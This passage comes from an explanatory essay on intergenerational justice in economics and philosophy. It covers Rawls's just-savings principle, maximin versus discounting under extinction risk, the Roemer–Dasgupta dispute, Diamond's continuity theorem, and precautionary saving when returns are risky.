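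Asheim resolves the conflict with a stricter kind of Nash equilibrium, in which each generation makes its best choice whatever stocks it inherits, given how later generations will respond. Under one further assumption, there is exactly one such equilibrium except in special cases. Dasgupta's charge therefore holds for some maximin plans with altruism, but not all. Where it holds, society has to give up the original maximin plan to get one that later generations will follow.

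### What the contractors have reason to want

All these models depend on how much people care about their descendants. Simmons pointed out that Dasgupta's rule gives zero saving if people do not care at all, and doubted that altruism is well enough established to build into a theory of justice.

Brandstedt tries to supply another motive. Rawls's parties want primary goods, such as liberties and income, which people need whatever their aims in life. Brandstedt adds to these goods the "sustainability of values", meaning some assurance that the things people value will continue. He draws on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argued that people would lose confidence in many of their activities if they knew that human life would not continue after their deaths. Cancer research is one example, because its benefits may take generations to arrive. The parties do not know their own projects, but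 they know that many projects depend on a future society, so they have reason to save for it.

Brandstedt prefers this proposal to Rawls's later condition that the parties must want earlier generations to have followed the principle they choose. He thinks that condition is ad hoc, since it requires people to have a particular desire and serves only to solve the savings problem. His own proposal is better motivated and answers Simmons's doubt about altruism, but it does not determine how much to save. People who value the future of their projects still have to weigh it against their own consumption, much as parents do with β, and they may save less than would benefit everyone.

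Mogensen's *The good news about just saving* uses evidential decision theory to defend Rawls's later condition. Rawls argued that self-interested parties would save nothing because they cannot change what their ancestors saved. That argument relies on causal decision theory, under which people should choose the act they expect to have the best effects. Under evidential decision theory, they should choose the act they would be most pleased to learn they were going to perform. Rawls assumes that all generations follow the principle the parties choose, so choosing a low saving rate would be evidence that their ancestors had saved little for them. The parties would therefore have a selfish reason to choose a higher rate.

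The same idea helps with the problem that saving affects who will exist. Different saving rates lead people to have children at different times and with different partners, and after enough generations the whole population is different. The parties might therefore want their ancestors to have saved exactly as they did, since otherwise they would probably never have been born. Then any history of saving would count as just. Mogensen replies that the parties already know they exist, so no choice of principle can be good or bad news about that, and they can ignore it.

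Mogensen gives a similar answer to an objection from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. Suppose one available principle would have the first generation consume everything and leave no descendants. The parties might infer that they must be the first generation, since no later generation could have that choice, and adopt the principle. Mogensen argues that this inference works only if their choice determines how many generations exist. If their choice is only evidence of how many exist, choosing a principle under which there are many leaves them unsure which one they belong to, and it may well be a later, richer one.

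Mogensen argues that Rawls needed evidential decision theory anyway, even among contemporaries, so adopting it is not another ad hoc repair. Rawls ignores the possibility that the parties will disagree, because they are all in the same position and will all reason alike. That similarity justifies ignoring disagreement if the parties follow evidential decision theory, since each party's own choice shows what the others will choose. A party who follows causal decision theory has to consider how likely the others are to choose differently, and what would happen if they did.

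Mogensen leaves open how much the parties would save, because that depends on the rule they use to weigh good news about their ancestors against the cost of their own saving. In our example, if people care only about their own consumption and every generation saves the same share of its wealth, the first generation would prefer that share to be zero, the second 50%, and the tenth 90%. If people don't know which generation they belong to and reason by maximin, they choose 50%, which again means zero net saving.

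The argument also applies only behind the veil of ignorance. Actual people can find out what their ancestors saved, so their own decision gives them no new evidence about it. Once they know, they no longer have the selfish reason to save, and the argument doesn't answer Dasgupta's question of why they would keep to the rule.

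## Maximin and discounting when humanity may not survive

In the models so far, generations follow one another forever. If humanity may die out, later generations are less likely to exist than earlier ones, which is a reason to save less for them. Dasgupta exempted only this reason for discounting from his criticism. The risk of extinction also shows what maximin implies about the number of generations, which was fixed in the earlier examples.

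### How a risk of extinction becomes a discount rate

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi described a choice behind a veil of ignorance much like the one Rawls later made famous. Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of being anyone, and so picks the society with the highest expected well-being. Rawls denied that people behind the veil have any basis for such probabilities. Dasgupta points out that Harsanyi's chooser can also dislike risk. Such a chooser gives less value to each further gain in well-being, and maximin is the limit as that dislike grows without bound.

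Equal chances are impossible with infinitely many generations, because equal probabilities could not add up to 1. Dasgupta and Heal dealt with this in chapter 9 of their 1979 textbook, using an argument that Menahem Yaari had devised for a consumer who does not know when she will die. If each generation that exists has a chance *p* of being the last (the hazard rate), generation *t* exists with probability (1 − *p*)^(t−1). Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern describe the chapter and extend its argument in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (2020). They make the chance of belonging to a generation proportional to the probability that it exists, so that chances are equal among the people who live.

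These probabilities of existence add up to 1/*p*, the expected number of generations. Dividing each by that total gives the chance of belonging to each generation, and expected well-being is

*p* [U₁ + (1 − *p*)U₂ + (1 − *p*)²U₃ + …].

If policy cannot change the hazard, the *p* in front is the same for every plan and does not affect the comparison. Plans can then be ranked by a discounted sum, in which the weight on well-being falls by a fraction *p* each generation. This discount reflects the chance that later generations will not exist, rather than less concern for them.

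Stern defended his time discount rate of 0.1% a year as an allowance for the risk of extinction. It implies a 90% chance that humanity survives a century, and it gives people living then 90% of our weight. Higher rates are hard to defend in the same way. The climate economist William Nordhaus uses 1.5% a year. Roemer (2009) calculates in *The ethics of distribution in a warming planet* that this rate would give people a century from now about 22% of our weight. If it represented the annual risk of extinction, humanity would have a 78% chance of dying out within the century.

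The argument also needs the expected number of people who will ever live to be finite. If the population grew by 1% a year for as long as humanity survived, and the risk of extinction were 0.1% a year, the expected total would be infinite, and no lottery over future people could give them equal chances in this sense.

### Maximin and the length of history

In an example of our own, every generation has a well-being of 1 and the risk of extinction is 2% a generation. The first generation can permanently cut that risk to 1% by giving up 1% of its well-being. This raises the expected number of generations from 50 to 100, and the expected sum of well-being from 50 to 99.99. Maximin still ranks the sacrifice as a change for the worse, because the lowest well-being falls from 1 to 0.99. The ranking would be the same even if the first generation gave up only a millionth of its well-being and this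 removed the risk of extinction.

Maximin can favour extinction. Suppose one future generation would have a well-being of 0.5 and all the others 1. If humanity dies out just before that generation, the lowest well-being anyone experiences is 1 rather than 0.5. Maximin therefore ranks the shorter history higher, however many generations would have lived after the worst-off one.

Harsanyi's chooser may do no better. Once policy affects the hazard, the *p* in front of the sum no longer drops out. A chooser who is certain to be someone who lives expects a well-being of 1 without the sacrifice and 0.9999 with it, so they reject it too. They accept it only if they might never exist and count that outcome as worth, say, zero. Chichilnisky and colleagues make this assumption to compare populations of different sizes. They imagine a fixed pool of possible people, so the average over the pool ranks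 policies the same way as the total. But they treat the hazard as beyond human control, as with supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts.

The objection to maximin therefore depends on the judgment that it is better for more people to live good lives. Many people will accept that judgment, but Rawls's parties can't derive it from not knowing which generation they belong to, because they still know that they exist.

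### Roemer's case for maximin

The American economist and political philosopher John Roemer agrees that possible extinction is the only good reason to discount well-being. He criticises two common alternatives, which treat humanity either as a single impatient consumer who lives for ever or as a family line in which parents care somewhat less about their children than about themselves. Both let the first generation's preferences decide how much everyone else counts. The extinction argument starts by weighting all generations equally, then discounts later ones because they might never exist.

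Roemer accepts that argument only for utilitarians, and he is not one. He regards a person's date of birth as morally arbitrary, so he thinks no generation should be better off than another unless the difference makes the worst off no worse off, as when one generation invents the steam engine for its own use and later ones inherit it. The resulting aim, which he calls sustainability, is maximin across generations, meaning the highest well-being that every generation can have.

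To allow for extinction, Roemer gives each possible history the well-being of its worst-off generation, then weights the histories by their probabilities. Unlike the earlier version of maximin, this one can choose how to divide a cake among infinitely many generations. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre (2010), in *Intergenerational justice when future worlds are uncertain*, found that it recommends the same division as utilitarianism. The lowest well-being in a history is never higher than that of its last generation, and the two are equal if the slices shrink over time. The expected minimum therefore cannot exceed the utilitarian total multiplied by *p*, the chance of extinction in each generation, and it equals that product on the utilitarian's best path, where the slices do shrink. If well-being is the logarithm of consumption and *p* is 2%, the first generation eats 2% of the cake and each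 later slice is 2% smaller than the one before.

Maximin and discounting recommend different paths when people can produce more. In one of Roemer's models, each unit of skilled labour spent on teaching yields about 20 units of skill in the next generation. At Stern's rate, weights fall by only 2.5% over 25 years, so well-being can grow much faster than the weights fall, and the discounted sum is infinite on many paths. Roemer shows that a standard way of comparing such paths favours those that almost starve the early generations. Maximin recommends the same path as it would if humanity were sure to survive, because a society this productive does not need to provide less for people who may never live. Roemer's *Intergenerational and international equity in a warming planet* (2011) reports the same result for a model with climate change, as long as the extinction hazard is below 0.24% a year.

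This is weaker evidence against Dasgupta than it looks. In Roemer's teaching model, doubling both consumption and educated leisure doubles well-being, and a utilitarian adds up well-being across generations with no aversion to inequality. If we apply an η above 1 to well-being, as Dasgupta recommends, each generation's contribution has an upper limit and the best discounted sum is finite. Roemer regards a higher η as an ad hoc repair, but his starving generations are a problem for a utilitarian who doesn't adopt it.

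Roemer does recognise that plain maximin puts no value on how long humanity lasts. His "extended maximin" gives a history of *T* generations the value

(1 + (*T* − 1)θ) × the lowest well-being,

where θ is between 0 and 1. At θ = 0 this is plain maximin, and at θ = 1 it multiplies the lowest well-being by the number of generations. In our example, the expected value is 1 + 49θ without the sacrifice and 0.99(1 + 99θ) with it. The sacrifice is worthwhile if θ exceeds about 0.0002, so even a tiny concern for the length of history is enough.

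Extended maximin also limits what the first generation must give up. At θ = 1 it would justify giving up to half of that generation's well-being, and at θ = 0.01 about a quarter, while the plain sum would justify giving up all of it. The compromise is attractive, but Roemer offers no way to choose θ, and the rule can still favour extinction. At θ = 1, a hundred generations are worth 40 if one has 0.4 and the rest have 1, while fifty generations that all have 1 are worth 50.

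Our example also differs from Roemer's models in letting policy affect the hazard of extinction. Roemer assumes for simplicity that it does not, though he calls this assumption highly unreasonable. Under his assumption, plain and extended maximin choose the same path whenever the discounted sum is infinite, so the extra term makes no difference in the economies he cares about most. The term matters when people can change the hazard.

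Roemer also relaxes maximin by suggesting that people may waive their claim to equal well-being because they want later generations to live better. In his calculations for a warming planet, the first generation could start permanent growth of 1% a year in the quality of life by accepting a quality of life less than 1% lower, a trade he finds appealing. People could also waive their claim to reduce the risk of extinction. But this would make the sacrifice optional, whereas a utilitarian would say that they ought to make it.

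### The exchange between Roemer and Dasgupta

Roemer published his argument in *Environmental & Resource Economics* in 2011 and criticised Dasgupta by name. In 2005 Dasgupta had doubted that well-being over one person's life and well-being across generations have the same mathematical form, but had added that it "helps enormously" in practice to assume so. Roemer found this amazing. He also asked who "society" is when Dasgupta says it may be impatient, since our great-grandchildren cannot be impatient to consume something now. He thought it circular to discount on the grounds that later generations will be richer, because their wealth depends on the policy we are trying to choose.

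The charge of circularity is mistaken. In the passage Roemer quotes, Dasgupta is discounting extra consumption, not well-being. A government deciding whether to build a dam can take a growth forecast as given, and if people will be richer by the time the dam pays off, an extra dollar will do them less good. When society chooses a whole plan at once, the same calculation determines both the growth rate and the discount rate, so neither is assumed in advance.

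Roemer's other two points are stronger, although Dasgupta had already conceded much of what they depend on. In his 2008 paper, Dasgupta says that the standard formula does not represent a self that lives through time, and that the philosophers' case against impatience is hard to rebut.

Dasgupta replied later in 2011, accusing Roemer of misreading other authors and of taking too narrow a view of the settings in which economists evaluate policies. He also defended ethical pluralism, which his 2008 paper illustrates by deriving the sum of well-being from Harsanyi's veil of ignorance, from a set of Koopmans's axioms, and from Ramsey's utilitarianism without discounting. People can therefore agree on the formula while disagreeing about its basis. In the same paper, Dasgupta writes that social ethics has "an irremediably democratic element". He argues that if a citizen is not persuaded that δ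 should be close to zero, her view counts as much as his, and economists should work out what other values imply.

In *Once More on Intergenerational Discounting in Climate-Change Analysis* (2013), Roemer repeated that everyone has an equal right to well-being regardless of when they are born, and that the only reason for discounting compatible with this right is the possibility that future generations won't exist. Dasgupta answered again in *Response to "Roemer, Mark 1+epsilon"* (2013), whose title suggests that he saw very little new in Roemer's second attempt.

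They disagree more about who may set the discount rate than about what it should be. If future people have a right to equal consideration, a majority of the living cannot vote it away, and future people have no vote. Roemer has the stronger argument here. But a right to equal consideration doesn't imply maximin, because an undiscounted sum also gives every generation's well-being the same weight. He needs the stronger claim that each generation is entitled to as high a level of well-being as any other, which a utilitarian will deny.

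### The dispute over continuity

A theorem that the American economist Peter Diamond published in 1965 seems to make equal treatment of generations impossible. It applies to any ranking of endless streams of well-being that meets three conditions. The ranking must be complete, so that any two streams can be compared. It must be monotonic, so that a stream is better if some generation gains and none loses. And it must be continuous, so that if every stream in a sequence is at least as good as some fixed stream, the stream that the sequence approaches is too. As Roemer presents the theorem, such a ranking must show impatience, meaning that if a later generation is better off than the first, swapping their levels of well-being is an improvement.

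Suppose every generation has 1, except for one that receives a bonus of 1. An impartial ranking would treat a bonus for the millionth generation as equal to a bonus for the first. But as the bonus moves later, any given generation eventually has only 1, so the stream approaches one with no bonus. By continuity, a stream with no bonus would then be as good as one with a bonus for the first generation, which monotonicity rules out. A bonus must therefore count for less if it comes late enough.

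Roemer would rather question the theorem's conditions. They exclude maximin, which is not monotonic because it ignores gains to anyone but the worst off. They also exclude the undiscounted sum, which gives an incomplete ranking because two infinite totals cannot be compared, and leximin, which is not continuous. Roemer doubts that our intuitions about sequences of infinite streams are good enough to dismiss all three.

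Dasgupta keeps continuity and faults the absolute priorities in Rawls's theory. Leximin shows the problem with these priorities in a case with only two generations. It ranks the levels 1.01 and 2 above 1 and 3, and would still do so if 1.01 were 1.000001, but the ranking reverses at exactly 1. Continuity has clear intuitive support here. It has much less in the case of the receding bonus, because the bonus never gets smaller, so one can reasonably accept Dasgupta's complaint about absolute priorities and still share Roemer's doubts about Diamond's theorem.

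In any case, the theorem would not determine how much to discount. Dasgupta notes that Koopmans's related axioms, which also imply impatience, are compatible with a very low δ. Koopmans was originally writing about an individual consumer. Chichilnisky and colleagues report that Diamond himself later argued against using such results to decide whether to discount the welfare of future generations.

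They also show that the risk of extinction removes much of the conflict. The receding bonus loses value because the generation due to receive it becomes less and less likely to exist. If well-being has upper and lower limits and the expected number of people is finite, a ranking can be complete, continuous and monotonic while giving equal treatment to everyone who gets to live.

### Saving when returns are risky

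Humanity may also survive and be poor. Dasgupta returns to his constant-return economy and lets the return vary randomly from year to year, around the same average of 4%. This gives η two jobs. Later generations will probably be richer, so a higher η favours saving less, as it did without risk. But a run of bad years could leave them very poor, and a higher η also makes that prospect worse, which favours saving more. The best share of output to save is approximately

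(*r* − δ)/(η*r*) + (η − 1)σ²/(2*r*),

where *r* is now the average return and σ measures how much returns vary from year to year (it is the standard deviation of the logarithm of 1 plus the return). The first term is the saving share without risk. The second is precautionary saving, which vanishes at η = 1.

Dasgupta reports that, with η = 3 and δ = 0.1%, saving rises from 32% of output without risk to 38% when σ equals the mean of that logarithm, and to 48% when σ is twice the mean. Using his formula, we get about 36% and 46% for the two cases with risk.

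If the risk is large enough, the best share reaches 100%. At any lower share, society could raise expected well-being by saving more, yet if it saves everything nobody ever consumes. Dasgupta concludes that no best policy exists. This happens when

σ²/2 ≥ ln(1 + δ)/(η(η − 1)) + ln(1 + *r*)/η.

The threshold for σ is about 0.20, or roughly 20 percentage points of return, when η = 2, and about 0.16 when η = 3 (Dasgupta gives 0.17).

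Dasgupta's inequality implies a consequence for maximin that he does not draw. Both terms on the right shrink towards zero as η rises, so the threshold does too, falling to about 0.09 at η = 10 and 0.03 at η = 100. The next table applies his formula to the milder of his two risks, a σ of about 0.038.

| η | Saved without risk | Saved with risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 51% |
| 3 | 32% | 36% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% |
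| 20 | 5% | 40% |
| 50 | 2% | 93% |
| Above about 53 | Under 2% | No best policy |

With any risk of this kind, however small, saving eventually stops falling as η rises and then climbs until there is no best policy, so maximin is no longer the limit. Applying maximin directly to the worst possible outcome makes all plans tie, because returns in this model can be arbitrarily bad and consumption can therefore fall arbitrarily close to zero under every plan.

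A Rawlsian could object that this depends on disasters being unboundedly bad. Dasgupta considers cutting off the worst returns, but knows of no principled place to do so. He also considers putting a lower limit on well-being, which Chichilnisky and colleagues assume throughout. A lower limit requires η to fall below 1 at very low consumption, so the rule would be least averse to inequality among the very poor, the people maximin is meant to protect.

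Dasgupta also doubts that the hazard of extinction is constant. If it rose fast enough, the distant future would become so unlikely that a best policy would exist again, but he sees no scientifically reasonable way to specify such a rise. The hazard might also fall. If it were 2% for each of the next five generations and 0.1% after that, the expected number of generations would be about 900, compared with 50 if it stayed at 2%. The discount rate would fall with the hazard, and people born after the dangerous period would have nearly equal weight with one another for a very long time.
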